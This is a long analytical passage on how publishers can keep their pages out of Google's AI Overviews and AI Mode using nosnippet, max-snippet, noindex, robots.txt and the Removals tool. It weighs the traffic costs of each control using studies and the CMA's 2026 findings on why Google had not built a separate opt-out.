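Structured data is a second gap, particularly for a recipe site. Google says the max-snippet limit does not apply where a publisher has "separately granted permission" for a use, such as through a licence agreement with Google or structured data in the page. A limit of 50 characters may therefore not cover ingredients and cooking times that the site labels as structured data. Wrapping the labels in data-nosnippet does not help, because Google can still use structured data there for search results.

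Google's entry for nosnippet contains no such exception, and Google's assurance to the CMA covered content on the page without qualification. But elsewhere in the specification, Google says that robots meta tags mostly do not affect structured data and that max-snippet:0 is equivalent to nosnippet. A cautious publisher would choose nosnippet over max-snippet:0 and delete any labels it does not want Google to use, although the recipe could then lose its place in the carousel.

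### Why one control governs display and AI use

All of these controls began as ways to manage previews. Until September 2019, a publisher could only allow or forbid text snippets. Google then announced max-snippet, which let sites choose how much text to offer, and data-nosnippet, which let them choose which parts, along with limits on image and video previews. Google had not yet put AI-written summaries in its results and did not mention AI in the announcement.

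Featured snippets need a minimum number of characters, so a low max-snippet value could keep a page out of them. Google would not publish the minimum, because it varied by language, and suggested that publishers experiment with lower values. Only nosnippet guaranteed an opt-out, so publishers who wanted to be certain of avoiding featured snippets already had to give up their ordinary description in search results.

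By trying lower max-snippet values, a publisher might find a length that was too short for a featured snippet but long enough for a modest description in the ordinary results. Google's guide to AI features gives no comparable minimum for AI Overviews. Under the guide, the only requirement is that Google can show the page with a snippet, so even a short one may leave the page eligible.

Google took the same approach with the Search Generative Experience (SGE), its early test of AI summaries. It added a sentence to the existing nosnippet entry instead of creating a new instruction, and made a matching addition to the max-snippet entry. Search Engine Roundtable quotes the nosnippet addition: "Google SGE overviews also will not show content blocked using nosnippet." Its article discussed paywalled journalism, which publishers often let Googlebot read in full so that people can find it through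 Search. SGE could use that text in its answers, and a newspaper that objected had to give up its snippets.

The early wording covered what SGE would "show", but not whether the model could read the page and paraphrase it. The internal slides, dated 12 April 2024, make this distinction, describing nosnippet as "positioned as display only" at that time. One option on the slides was to create no new controls but to present nosnippet publicly as a limit on grounding as well.

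By March 2025, Google's documentation had replaced the sentence about what the summaries would show with the broader one about direct input. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) concluded that Google seemed to have taken this option. A Google spokesperson told The Verge that the slides were an early list of options and did not reflect the company's eventual decisions, according to a statement reproduced in techyes' *Google ai overviews search publisher data choice*. But the published rules on nosnippet ended up very close to what the slide proposed.

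Extending the old control to AI Overviews was practical. Google trains the models behind AI Overviews to stay close to search snippets, so it makes sense for the system to skip pages that have none. Google also had only one rule to explain, and publishers that already used nosnippet to avoid featured snippets were automatically excluded from AI Overviews.

But Google's own meta tags show that a snippet rule can distinguish between products. Google recognises two names in them, "googlebot" and "googlebot-news". A newspaper that uses this line loses its snippets in Google News and keeps them in ordinary web search:

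```
<meta name="googlebot-news" content="nosnippet">
```

The cookery site needed an equivalent name for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but Google offered none. Google ignores any name in the tag that it does not recognise, so a site owner who invented one would have got no protection and no error message.

### When the markup does not take effect

A correct tag has no effect until Googlebot fetches the page again, which can take months if Google's systems classify the page as rarely needing a refresh. Until then, AI Overviews can keep using Google's existing copy of the recipe.

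This confused enough publishers that Google added a troubleshooting section to its guide in June 2025, less than a month after first publishing the guide. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Troubleshooting On Blocking Content From AI Mode & AI Overviews* (2025) reproduces the advice. Google tells site owners to check the code Googlebot received, using the URL Inspection tool, and then wait for Google to crawl the page again. They can also request an earlier crawl.

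Waiting is a poor option if an AI Overview attributes the wrong oven temperature to the site. Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, has a faster tool, but it also temporarily hides the page from ordinary results. In January 2026, the CMA suggested that Google might have to adapt the tool so that a publisher could quickly remove a page from only the AI features.

Nosnippet works only if Googlebot can crawl the page. If a publisher adds the tag to a page but also disallows Googlebot in robots.txt, Googlebot won't read the tag, so Google won't apply it.

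If a developer forgets to close a div with data-nosnippet, Google excludes everything after it from the snippet, which could be the whole article. Some sites add the attribute with JavaScript after the page loads. Google advises against this for text already on the page, because it may read the page before the script runs and does not guarantee that it will run the script at all.

When two instructions conflict, Google applies the more restrictive one. If the site's template puts nosnippet on every page and an editor adds max-snippet:50 to the marmalade cake recipe, the recipe gets no snippet. To get the 50 characters, the editor has to find and remove the nosnippet tag.

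### The three conditions

According to Google's documentation and its answer to the CMA, nosnippet keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also prevents both features from showing the page as a supporting link, because the page is no longer eligible for a snippet. Google-Extended does not keep the text out of these features. Setting max-snippet above 0, or applying data-nosnippet to only part of a page, still leaves the remaining text available to them.

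All three controls fail the condition that the ordinary listing should stay the same. Nosnippet has the most visible effect because it removes the description. Max-snippet can shorten the description, and data-nosnippet restricts the text Google can choose for it.

The effect of nosnippet on ranking is harder to judge. Google's specification describes it as a limit on previews and AI input, without mentioning any effect on ranking. The CMA, however, thought that using it was "likely to affect" a publisher's ranking as well as its traffic. It reasoned that searchers lose the text that helps them decide whether to click. That explains a fall in traffic better than a fall in ranking, since a page could keep its place in the results and still lose many readers.

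## What removing snippets costs in traffic

The best-known figure for what publishers lose without snippets comes from Google, which published it while arguing that snippets were good for publishers. In early 2019, as the European Union was settling the final text of a copyright directive, Google objected that Article 11 of the draft could ban search engines from showing even very short extracts of news stories without a contract.

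Google had already faced a version of this dispute in Germany. Fortune (2019) reports that when some press publishers there tried to make Google pay for the extracts in Google News, it stopped listing their articles. Their traffic collapsed, and they gave Google a temporary exemption that lasted for years. By this account the publishers lost their listings altogether, so the episode doesn't show how much traffic they would have lost if Google had removed only the extracts. Google's own experiment gives a closer estimate.

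### Google's 2019 experiment

Google's *Now is the time to fix the EU copyright directive*, a blog post of 7 February 2019, describes a test on searches in the EU to see what would happen if Search could show only web addresses and very short fragments of headlines, without preview images. News publishers lost substantial traffic in every version tested. In what Google called a moderate version, which showed "the publication title, URL, and video thumbnails", their traffic fell by 45%. Many people went to non-news sites, social media and video sites instead. They also searched more, which Google put down to people looking for other ways to find the information.

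This version probably removed more than nosnippet does. A page with nosnippet keeps its title and may keep a photograph. "Publication title" could mean the article's headline or only the newspaper's name, and if it meant the name, searchers saw almost nothing about the story. With nosnippet, the cookery site's listing would still show "Marmalade cake", which is most of what people need to know before clicking. The 45% figure therefore looks too high for nosnippet.

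But the figure could also be too low for a single publisher that uses nosnippet. Google measured the loss to news publishers as a group and apparently stripped down all their results, so a reader choosing between two newspapers would have found both listings equally bare. When only one publisher uses nosnippet, its rivals' listings keep their full descriptions, and its readers can click on one of those instead.

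Google didn't publish enough detail to settle which effect is larger. The post doesn't give the number of users, the duration or a margin of error, and it doesn't separate people looking for a particular newspaper from people looking for a topic. Google was also lobbying against Article 11, so it had an interest in reporting a large number. Results pages in 2019 also had no AI Overviews. Someone who scrolls past an Overview today may be more eager to open a source, or may be less willing to try a link with no description.

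It would be wrong to call 45% the price of nosnippet, then, but it is reasonable evidence that previews matter a great deal.

### Lost clicks and lost ranking

The CMA relied on this experiment in January 2026. It described the reduced display as "broadly in line" with what searchers see when a publisher uses nosnippet, and noted that the research predated generative AI in Search. It also cited internal Google data on the same point but redacted the results.

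All this evidence supports the CMA's claim that nosnippet reduces clicks. The CMA published no separate evidence for its other claim, that nosnippet was also likely to affect ranking.

Removing a page's description could also lower its ranking if Google's ranking systems treat searchers' choices as a sign of quality. The page would attract fewer clicks, slip down the results, and then attract fewer still. The CMA did not explain this mechanism, though the redacted data may be relevant to it. A short experiment on some of Google's users would probably not detect such a slow change, so any effect on ranking would be in addition to the 45%.

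Google says it ranks results only by relevance and quality. The CMA had separately proposed a fair ranking rule that would require Google to disregard whether a publisher had opted out of its generative AI features. In its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), Google said it already complied and pointed out that a year of investigation had produced no evidence of unfair ranking. That is a fair answer to the suspicion of a deliberate penalty, but removing snippets could still lower a page's ranking indirectly by reducing its clicks. An imperfect experiment supports the claim that removing snippets reduces clicks. The further claim that this affects ranking is plausible but unproven.

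### What an AI Overview costs a site that stays in

A publisher that keeps its snippets also loses visits, because the AI Overview answers some of its readers first. Google measured this loss in the internal experiment whose result the CMA redacted. Google showed or withheld the Overview at random, so the fall in clicks should be due to the Overview. The CMA also redacted something that the experiment did not account for, but it called the effect of Google's generative AI on publishers' traffic "significant".

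The most widely quoted public figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the browsing of 900 consenting American adults in March 2025 and collected 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after viewing 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

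The summaries did not necessarily cause the gap between 15% and 8%. Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than for others. In Pew's data, 60% of queries that began with a question word produced one, compared with only 8% of queries of one or two words. Someone who asks how long to bake a cake may want a single number and might not have clicked on anything even without a summary. Pew also had to repeat the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so it will have misclassified some where a summary had appeared or disappeared since the original search.

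Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection on the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The gap remained after they accounted for the length and form of each query and for the fact that some people click more than others. For the simplest queries in their model, the odds of a click were roughly half as high when an Overview appeared, and the difference was somewhat smaller for longer queries. They still declined to say that Overviews caused the fall, because they had only observed people without changing what anyone saw.

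For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 American users of Chrome on desktop computers. Each installed an extension that recorded their browsing for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 randomly chosen participants, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google's normal page. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

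Overviews appeared, or would have appeared without the extension, on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, and people who did not see it made 0.61, so the Overview cut clicks by about 38%. It also raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 72%. As a check, the two groups clicked at much the same rate on searches that would not have triggered an Overview, where the extension had nothing to remove.

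Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Removing an Overview that appeared lower down made no difference. Google does not place Overviews at random, so differences between the searches may explain some of this contrast. The first ordinary result below a top-placed Overview lost the most, getting 0.12 clicks per search with the Overview and 0.23 without it. A cookery site that usually ranks first for marmalade cake therefore stands to lose more than the average figure.

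This is the best public measurement so far, but the participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, and results may differ on phones. The estimate has barely changed since the first version in April. PPC Land reports that the 17 June revision put the fall in clicks at 39.8%. Agarwal and Sen also sent a third group to AI Mode for all their searches. Those who kept using it clicked through to publishers much less than people using normal Search, but so many dropped out or bypassed the extension that the researchers treat the result as exploratory.

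Individual sites can fare very differently from the average, and some publishers may gain from staying in AI Overviews. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) examined how the American launch of AI Overviews affected Wikipedia. According to Agarwal and Sen, it compared English articles with their counterparts in other languages, which the launch presumably did not affect. The paper contrasts its Wikipedia result with other research that found a positive effect on engagement with Reddit, and suggests that the outcome depends on how an Overview changes a site's visibility.

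Industry figures are harder to interpret because they cannot separate the effect of AI Overviews from changes in ranking, competition from chatbots or falling interest in a site. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body, in which premium publishers' traffic from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025 was a median of 10% lower than a year earlier. The paper also reports that The Planet D, a travel blog, closed after losing 90% of its traffic. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the blog lost half its traffic in 2024, shortly after Overviews launched, so the two figures may cover different periods. The same article reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but Overviews did not exist for the first two of those three years.

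### Google's reply

In its response to the CMA, Google denied that recent changes to Search had harmed publishers. Elsewhere, it has made two arguments that, if right, would make a fall in clicks per search matter less. The first is that people who click from a page with an Overview are better visitors. The second, which Google repeated in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* in June 2026, is that generative AI leads people to search more often and ask "entirely new kinds of questions", which gives websites new chances to reach them.

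Agarwal and Sen found no evidence that Overviews send sites better visitors. In a later article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, they report that people who clicked through to a site stayed about as long, and left immediately about as often, whether or not they had been seeing Overviews.

Publishers would have had trouble checking this. The CMA had proposed that Google supply data on the quality of clicks, and Google replied that publishers could already judge the value of a visit by combining their own analytics with Search Console. But the CMA pointed out that Google did not tell publishers how often their pages appeared in Overviews. Publishers could see how long a visitor from Google stayed, but not whether the visitor had come from a results page with an Overview.

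The argument that Overviews prompt new questions is harder to dismiss. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how often the two groups searched, but two weeks is too short to show whether people gradually bring more questions to Google because they expect an answer there. Some growth of that kind seems likely, but if an Overview cuts clicks from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, the number of searches that show one must grow by about 60% to restore websites' total clicks. The extra clicks would not necessarily go to the sites that had lost the earlier ones.

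Google has also worked on the links inside Overviews. The CMA reports that their click-through rate more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2025, but redacted both rates. In Agarwal and Sen's data, these links supplied about 8% of all clicks, so they replaced only a small part of the clicks that ordinary links lost.

### Why the two losses add up

Nosnippet takes a publisher's text out of the Overview, but the Overview stays on the page, so a publisher that gives up its snippets can still lose readers to it.

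If the cookery site adds nosnippet to its marmalade cake recipe, Google can still show a baking time from other sites' recipes at the top of the results page, and the cookery site's own link appears below it with no description. Pew found that 88% of AI summaries cited at least three sources and only 1% cited a single source, so for most questions Google has other material to draw on. An exclusive news story or an original product test might be an exception, at least until other sites report it.

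As a hypothetical example, suppose the cookery site gets 100,000 clicks a month from Google's ordinary results, and 30,000 of them come from queries that then gain an Overview. That 30% is an assumption, between the 18% of searches with an Overview in Pew's data and the 42% in Agarwal and Sen's. If clicks on those queries fall in the ratio 15 to 8, as in Pew's comparison, the site keeps 16,000 of the 30,000 and loses 14,000, which leaves it with 86,000 clicks a month.

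If it now adds nosnippet to every page and loses 45% of what remains, it ends up with 47,300.

| Illustrative case | Monthly clicks |
|---|---|
| No Overviews | 100,000 |
| Overviews appear, site keeps its snippets | 86,000 |
| Overviews appear, site uses nosnippet and loses 20% | 68,800 |
| Overviews appear, site uses nosnippet and loses 45% | 47,300 |
| Nosnippet makes every Overview disappear, site loses 45% | 55,000 |

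The last row assumes an effect that nosnippet doesn't have, and the site still gets fewer clicks than if it had done nothing. Even with that effect, the site would gain clicks overall only if the loss from missing snippets were less than 14%.

Several of these inputs could be wrong. Pew's gap may overstate the effect of Overviews, but using Agarwal and Sen's 38% instead changes little. The site would then get 88,600 clicks with its snippets and about 48,700 without them. The 45% is the least reliable input, for the reasons above, and nobody has measured how a missing snippet and an Overview interact on the same page. The calculation also leaves out clicks on links inside Overviews, which the site would lose by removing its snippets.

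The rows with Overviews stay in the same order whatever the inputs. As long as the Overview stays, nosnippet wins back few or none of the readers lost to the Overview, so almost any loss from the missing description leaves the site worse off. This made nosnippet impractical for a publisher that depends on traffic, whether it would lose 45% or 20% of its visits from Google Search. In the CMA's sample of 13 news publishers, Google Search supplied about 28% of traffic, not counting the Discover feed. Losing 45% of that would remove about one in eight of such a publisher's total visits.

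A publisher might still accept losing traffic if it earns most of its money from subscribers who come to the site directly, or if it cares more about an Overview garbling its safety advice. It might also hope to put pressure on Google, since Agarwal and Sen note that AI answers could get worse if many good publishers withheld their work. But many publishers would have to act together, and the first to use nosnippet would lose readers to those that waited.

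Publishers also could not easily measure how leaving AI Overviews would, by itself, affect their traffic. One told the CMA that it wanted to test whether Overviews brought it new readers or took existing ones, and to adjust its controls accordingly. It could have added nosnippet to a few hundred pages and tracked their traffic, but if visits fell, it would not have known whether the cause was the pages' absence from Overviews or the missing snippets under their links.

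## Noindex and blocking Googlebot

Google's remaining controls keep a page out of AI Overviews and AI Mode by taking it out of Google Search. The noindex instruction lets Googlebot read a page but keeps it out of the results. A Disallow rule in robots.txt stops Googlebot from fetching the page. The Removals tool in Search Console hides a page for about six months.

### Noindex

The cookery site can add noindex to its marmalade cake recipe with a meta tag, just as it would add nosnippet:

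```
<meta name="robots" content="noindex">
```

Again, "googlebot" in place of "robots" limits the instruction to Google, and the server can send it as a header for files without meta tags. On Apache, a common web server program, these lines add it to every PDF on the site:

```
<Files ~ "\.pdf$">
Header set X-Robots-Tag "noindex"
</Files>
```

Once Googlebot has fetched the recipe page and read the noindex tag, Google drops the page from its results, even if other sites link to it, according to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*. AI Overviews and AI Mode retrieve pages from the same index, so the recipe page disappears from them too.

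Like nosnippet, noindex has no effect until Googlebot recrawls the page. Search Console's Page Indexing report lists pages where Googlebot found a noindex rule, so the owner can check whether it has read the tag. Google doesn't support noindex in robots.txt, where some owners put it to cover many pages at once.

A related instruction, `unavailable_after`, works like noindex with a start date. The site could use it to remove the page for a Christmas baking competition from search results once the competition has closed.

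Google still collects pages marked noindex. Googlebot has to keep fetching a page to see that the tag is still there, and Google defines noindex only as an instruction not to show the page in search results. A publisher that also objects to AI training therefore can't assume that noindex prevents it.

### A Disallow rule for Googlebot

To stop the collection itself, the site needs a rule in robots.txt:

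```
User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /recipes/
```

This rule stops Googlebot from fetching anything in the recipes directory. A single slash after "Disallow:" would block the whole site. Unlike a Google-Extended rule, it has a visible effect in the server logs, because Googlebot stops visiting the blocked pages. Other crawlers often pretend to be Googlebot, so an owner who still sees the name in the logs should check the visitor's IP address against Google's published list before concluding that Google has ignored the rule.

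The recipe's address can still appear in the results. Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* says the file is mainly meant to stop crawlers from overloading a site and is "not a mechanism for keeping a web page out of Google". If a baking blog links to the recipe with the words "marmalade cake", Google can learn from the link that the page exists and roughly what it is about, and may then list the address without a description. Google also won't crawl the recipe's photographs unless another page that it can crawl uses them.

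The listing for a page blocked by a Disallow rule looks much like one with nosnippet, but Google has less information to match it to searches. Google can read the recipe under nosnippet and match it to a search about egg substitutes, whereas under a Disallow rule it has only the page's address and the text of links from other sites.

The rule should also keep the recipe out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, because Google has no text to use and the page isn't eligible for a snippet. Google might still use the copy that Googlebot collected before the site added the rule, and Google's introduction doesn't give a timetable for discarding it.

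### Why the two don't work together

If a site owner adds both noindex and a Disallow rule for extra protection, the noindex has no effect, because Googlebot can't read a tag on a page it isn't allowed to fetch. A Disallow rule disables nosnippet for the same reason.

Suppose the cookery site adds a noindex tag and a Disallow rule at the same time. Googlebot reads the new robots.txt file first and doesn't crawl the recipe. Months later, the recipe's address still appears in searches for marmalade cake because the baking blog links to it, though it has no description. The owner checks the page, finds a correct noindex tag and concludes that Google is ignoring it. To fix this, the owner has to remove the Disallow rule so that Googlebot can read the tag.

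Google's Martin Splitt has warned site owners against using noindex and a robots.txt disallow on the same page, which Search Engine Journal's *Google on robots txt when to use noindex vs disallow* lists as a common mistake. Some advice makes this mistake easier to make. When Search Engine Roundtable reported similar guidance from Google's John Mueller in 2021, it added that noindex "trumps robots.txt directives". Noindex is the right choice for removing a page, but it does not override a robots.txt disallow on the same page.

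The mistake does limited harm to a publisher worried only about AI Overviews, because Google still can't fetch the text. It does more harm to a publisher that wanted to keep the page out of search results entirely.

### The Removals tool

An owner who can't wait for Googlebot can request a quicker removal in Search Console by opening the Removals tool, selecting "Temporary Removals" and then "New Request", and entering the page's address. A request can cover one page or every address that begins the same way, such as everything under `/recipes/`. Processing usually takes up to a day, according to Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool*, though Google may refuse a request.

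The removal lasts about six months, after which the page can return. To make it permanent, the owner also has to delete the page, put it behind a password or add noindex. Google advises against using robots.txt for this. It makes sense to add noindex first and then request the temporary removal, so that the page is hidden even before Googlebot reads the tag.

Google describes the tool as blocking search results and doesn't mention AI Overviews by name. The CMA understood the tool to work similarly to noindex, at least in general search, which the CMA defines as including AI Overviews and AI Mode.

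The tool has a second option, which clears a page's snippet until Google next indexes the page. Google describes the option's effect only on the snippet, so publishers can't rely on it to correct an AI Overview.

### How the three procedures do on the test

| Procedure | Does Googlebot still fetch the page? | What can remain in the results | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noindex | Yes | Nothing | As long as the tag stays on the page |
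| Disallow rule for Googlebot | No | The address, without a description | As long as the rule stays in robots.txt |
| Removals tool | Yes | Nothing | About six months |

Noindex, the Removals tool and blocking Googlebot should all meet the first condition for a working opt-out, by keeping the page's content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. They fail the second because each changes or removes the page's ordinary listing. The ranking condition hardly applies to noindex or the Removals tool, since both take the page out of the results. A page that Googlebot can't read may still appear there, but it would probably rank lower than before.

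Noindex and blocking Googlebot keep a page's text out of the AI features no better than nosnippet does, and they also remove the rest of the page's search listing.

### Why Google named the Googlebot rule as the control

Google presented rules for Googlebot as the relevant control from the start. When Google-Extended launched in September 2023, a spokesperson told site owners to keep using robots.txt rules for Googlebot and the noindex tag to manage their content in Search, "including experiments like Search Generative Experience". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Is The New Google Crawler To Block Bard Or Google AI* (2023) quoted the statement the next day.

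Google later took the same position in its guide to AI features, which treated AI as part of Search. Under that position, a publisher that didn't want to appear in an AI Overview could opt out of Search. The guide also recommended allowing crawling in robots.txt as good practice for any site that wants to be found, so Google was advising publishers against using the control it offered them.

The guide still named the Googlebot rule as the control in July 2026. By December, Google had rewritten the guide to refer instead to a range of controls, including the separate opt-out it had released since July.

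A robots.txt rule has a name, which normally identifies a crawler, and a path. The path lets a publisher choose which pages to block, so the cookery site can block its recipes and leave its restaurant reviews open. Googlebot has smartphone and desktop versions, but a publisher cannot select between them because both use the same name in robots.txt, and both collect pages for Search anyway. The ordinary listing and AI Overviews both rely on the copy they fetch, so the site can withhold a recipe only from both or from neither.

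Google says that blocking Googlebot also affects Discover and every other Search feature, along with Google Images, Google Video and Google News. A newspaper that blocked Googlebot because of AI Overviews would give up all of these. Google could have avoided the problem by using separate crawlers for search and AI, or by adding a robots.txt name that covered AI use inside Search, as Google-Extended covers AI use outside it.

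### What a publisher loses without Google Search

More than 90% of searches in the United Kingdom take place on Google, so a British publisher that leaves Google would replace only a small part of the readers it lost, even if every other search engine sent it twice as many as before.

The CMA used 13 responses to its requests for information to measure how much news and press publishers depend on Google. Google Search and Discover together supplied 37% of the publishers' online referrals, more than all other third-party sources combined, such as social media and rival search engines. Since those other sources supplied less than 37%, at least a quarter of visits came through no third party, presumably from readers who went straight to the site.

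The 37% figure is the better one here because it includes Discover, which blocking Googlebot also affects. The 28% figure for Google Search leaves Discover out. By the previous section's rough arithmetic, such a publisher might lose one visit in eight by using nosnippet, while leaving Search puts more than one in three at risk.

A publisher would keep some of those visits. Some regular readers use Google only to reach a newspaper they already have in mind, and if the link disappeared they could type the address or open the paper's app. With a Disallow rule, they might still find the bare address in the results. Readers who search for a topic without a particular newspaper in mind are much harder to keep, and publishers also find new regular readers among them.

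One publisher gave the CMA an internal document projecting that losing all organic traffic, meaning visits from unpaid search results, would cost it about £5 million a year in advertising and subscription revenue. The CMA withheld the publisher's name, so readers can't judge how serious that loss would be for the business. The figure is also only one company's projection. Still, the publisher expected to lose subscription revenue as well as advertising, so having subscribers doesn't necessarily protect a publisher that loses its search traffic.

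The CMA concluded from Google's position in search that publishers had "no realistic option but to allow their content to be crawled". A publisher can block Googlebot with two lines in robots.txt, and Google will obey them, but most publishers depend too much on readers from Search to do this.

The 37% comes only from news and press organisations, but the conclusion covers publishers in general. A shop or a cookery site may depend on Google more or less than a newspaper does. I think the broader conclusion still holds, because Google's share of searches is the same for all of them. The exceptions would be sites that get few readers from search.

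The CMA was also concerned that publishers' reliance on Search gave Google access to content for AI answers that its competitors could not match. A publisher can block OpenAI's GPTBot without losing its place in Google's results, so OpenAI can't count on getting the publisher's pages through its crawler.

Corint Media and Movement for an Open Web argued in the consultation that publishers had let Google crawl their pages only to display and link to them in search results, and that generative AI went beyond that purpose. The CMA kept its decision separate from copyright policy and didn't rule on this argument. But if publishers couldn't realistically block Googlebot, not blocking it is weak evidence that they agreed to everything Google later did with their pages.

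### Pages worth removing

Removal makes sense for a page that gains little from being in Search. Mueller's rule of thumb in 2021 was to remove a page only if it wasn't ranking for searches the owner cared about, and otherwise to improve it. On the cookery site, candidates for removal might include the newsletter thank-you page or an old notice about a cancelled class.

Many sites have both kinds of page. The CMA's final decision referred to publishers with a mix of content that they could and could not realistically withdraw from Search. A financial publisher might sell detailed research to clients who receive it by email, and publish free news to attract new clients. It would lose little by putting noindex on the research and leaving the news in the results. If the research is confidential, it needs a password too, because anyone with the address can still open a page marked noindex.

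The Removals tool suits emergencies. If the cookery site discovers it has described a cake containing almonds as nut-free, keeping the recipe off Google for a few days is better than having the error repeated. The owner can correct the recipe, hide it, ask Google to crawl it again and then cancel the removal.

Removing a page from Search does not remove other copies of its text. If the site puts noindex on the printable PDF of its marmalade cake recipe but not on the main page, Google can still use the main page for an AI Overview. If the site withdraws its own page after licensing the recipe to a newspaper that stays in Search, Google can still use the newspaper's copy.

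## Why Google had not built a separate opt-out

About 20 months after launching AI Overviews in the United States, Google said it was exploring a separate opt-out. Most of the public evidence about the delay comes from Google's internal slides of April 2024 on publisher controls and from its exchanges with the CMA. In those exchanges, Google was mostly arguing about what the CMA should require next, so its reasons for limiting a future control may not be the reasons it had not built one earlier.

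### Whether Google could have built it

Google itself said a separate opt-out was possible, so impossibility does not explain why it had not built one. Before the January consultation, Google told the CMA that a control over grounding in Search was technically feasible. In its formal response of 25 February 2026, it wrote that it had reviewed the proposal for such a control and considered it "achievable".

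Google told the CMA that building a separate opt-out would involve "massive complexity", because the control would have to connect directly with the systems that crawl, index and serve pages. The CMA thought this overstated the difficulty, because Google already offered controls for single pages and even parts of pages, so a new one could largely use the existing architecture. The CMA redacted Google's estimate of when the control could go live, so outsiders can't judge how large the job was.

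The nosnippet rule is good evidence that a separate opt-out was possible, since it already kept a page's text out of AI Overviews while leaving the page in the index. A separate opt-out needed to do the same without removing the page's search snippet. This may have taken substantial engineering, but Google already had part of the mechanism.

Google resisted page-level controls for longer. It argued against them in February, but later confirmed to the CMA that it could introduce them if given nine months. It also warned that the work could harm both Google and publishers if the industry settled on a different standard. Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association thought the controls would be simpler to build. They suggested a tag like the ones Google already supported, which the cookery site could add as one line in the recipe's code.

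Google may not have been able to have an opt-out ready when AI Overviews launched in May 2024, because the feature was new and changing quickly. But if the nine-month figure is even roughly right, a team that started on launch day would have finished by February 2025, before Google began testing AI Mode. Technical difficulty may explain part of the delay, but probably not all of it.

### Whether AI can be separated from Search

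Google also told the CMA that Search is "an integrated product and not merely a collection of separable features". Google was arguing against giving publishers separate performance data for each feature, but the CMA also considered the point as an argument about controls. Google said AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as one experience, because people can move between them without losing the context of their question.

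This is a reasonable argument against giving publishers separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but a weak one against a single switch for both, which is all the cookery site needed. The CMA decided not to require separate switches, partly because too many options could make it harder for publishers to choose.

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, gave a more technical version of the integration argument at the remedies trial on 6 May 2025. The Department of Justice wanted the court to make Google offer publishers a training opt-out for each AI model and another opt-out for each AI product. *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes Reid as saying that under such a rule "every single feature on the page needs a different model". She said this would require a large investment in hardware and chips, and that Google would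 struggle to keep so many models fast and efficient.

Her reasoning works for training. Suppose the cookery site wants its recipe in AI Mode but not in AI Overviews, and Google has trained one model for both on the recipe. What the model learned from the recipe could still affect the Overviews it writes. To honour the site's choice fully, Google would need to train one model with the recipe and another without it.

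Grounding doesn't have this problem, because the recipe reaches the model only when somebody asks a question. Google could supply the recipe when the model writes an AI Mode answer and leave it out when the same model writes an Overview. Reid's objection therefore explains why Google might refuse the Department of Justice's full proposal, but not why it had no opt-out from grounding.

### The risk of misranking

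Google's most detailed technical objection concerned fine-tuning. It told the CMA that it uses fine-tuned models for several tasks in Search, including interpreting queries and ranking pages. If a publisher withheld its pages from fine-tuning, those models might become worse at identifying what the pages were about, and Google might rank the pages too low.

For example, a model that has learned from many baking sites might recognise that a page titled "Seville orange sponge" is a good result for someone searching for marmalade cake. If most baking sites had withdrawn their pages from fine-tuning, the model might miss the connection. Google called the division between "generative" and "ranking" models a false dichotomy, because a model can take on new purposes over time. It said enforcing the division would probably mean maintaining duplicate models.

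This problem doesn't apply to grounding, because withholding a page from one answer doesn't change the model's parameters. The ranking systems can still process the recipe in the index and evaluate it as before. Otherwise, a publisher that used the opt-out could lose its place in the ordinary results. Google accepted this distinction, telling the CMA that the problems it had raised about training and fine-tuning would not arise if the control covered only grounding and display.

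Google suggested that a grounding opt-out could indirectly hurt a publisher, because a site that left AI Overviews would have fewer chances to attract clicks, which could affect its traffic. The CMA treated this as a possible second-order effect on ranking, but it could happen without Google changing how it ranks pages.

Many publishers objected to the CMA leaving fine-tuning out of its January proposal because they worried that Google could use it to get around an opt-out from grounding. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and Guardian Media Group also disputed Google's technical account. They argued that the generative and ranking systems were already separate and could stay that way without much difficulty.

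Google's position then changed. In February it had described a control over fine-tuning for the AI features as one of several "unworkable alternatives". By the final decision in June, it had confirmed to the CMA that it could respect Google-Extended when fine-tuning models used only to write AI answers in Search. It did not expect to need an additional control.

The word "exclusively" avoids much of the misranking problem, because a model that Google also uses to rank pages falls outside the commitment and can keep learning from the site. Google had therefore accepted a narrower control than the one it had called unworkable. The CMA also thought Google could limit any loss of quality because its index was so large and it could pay for content it needed. It concluded that the benefits of covering fine-tuning outweighed the remaining risk to ranking.

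### Harm to users and extra crawling

Google warned in February that page-level opt-outs could confuse users and make their experience "fragmented and inconsistent". For example, someone might ask AI Mode how to bake a marmalade cake and get an answer based on a cookery site's recipe, then ask about egg substitutes and get an answer from another source because the first site had opted out its page on substitutes. But nosnippet and noindex already create such gaps, and users would probably not notice them.

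The CMA reported in January that Google had identified no particular drawback for users from a simpler control, limited to grounding and display. The CMA itself suggested that if Google had fewer pages to draw on, its answers might get worse and people might take longer to find what they wanted. Across Britain, even a few extra seconds on each affected AI Overview could add up to millions of pounds' worth of users' time a year.

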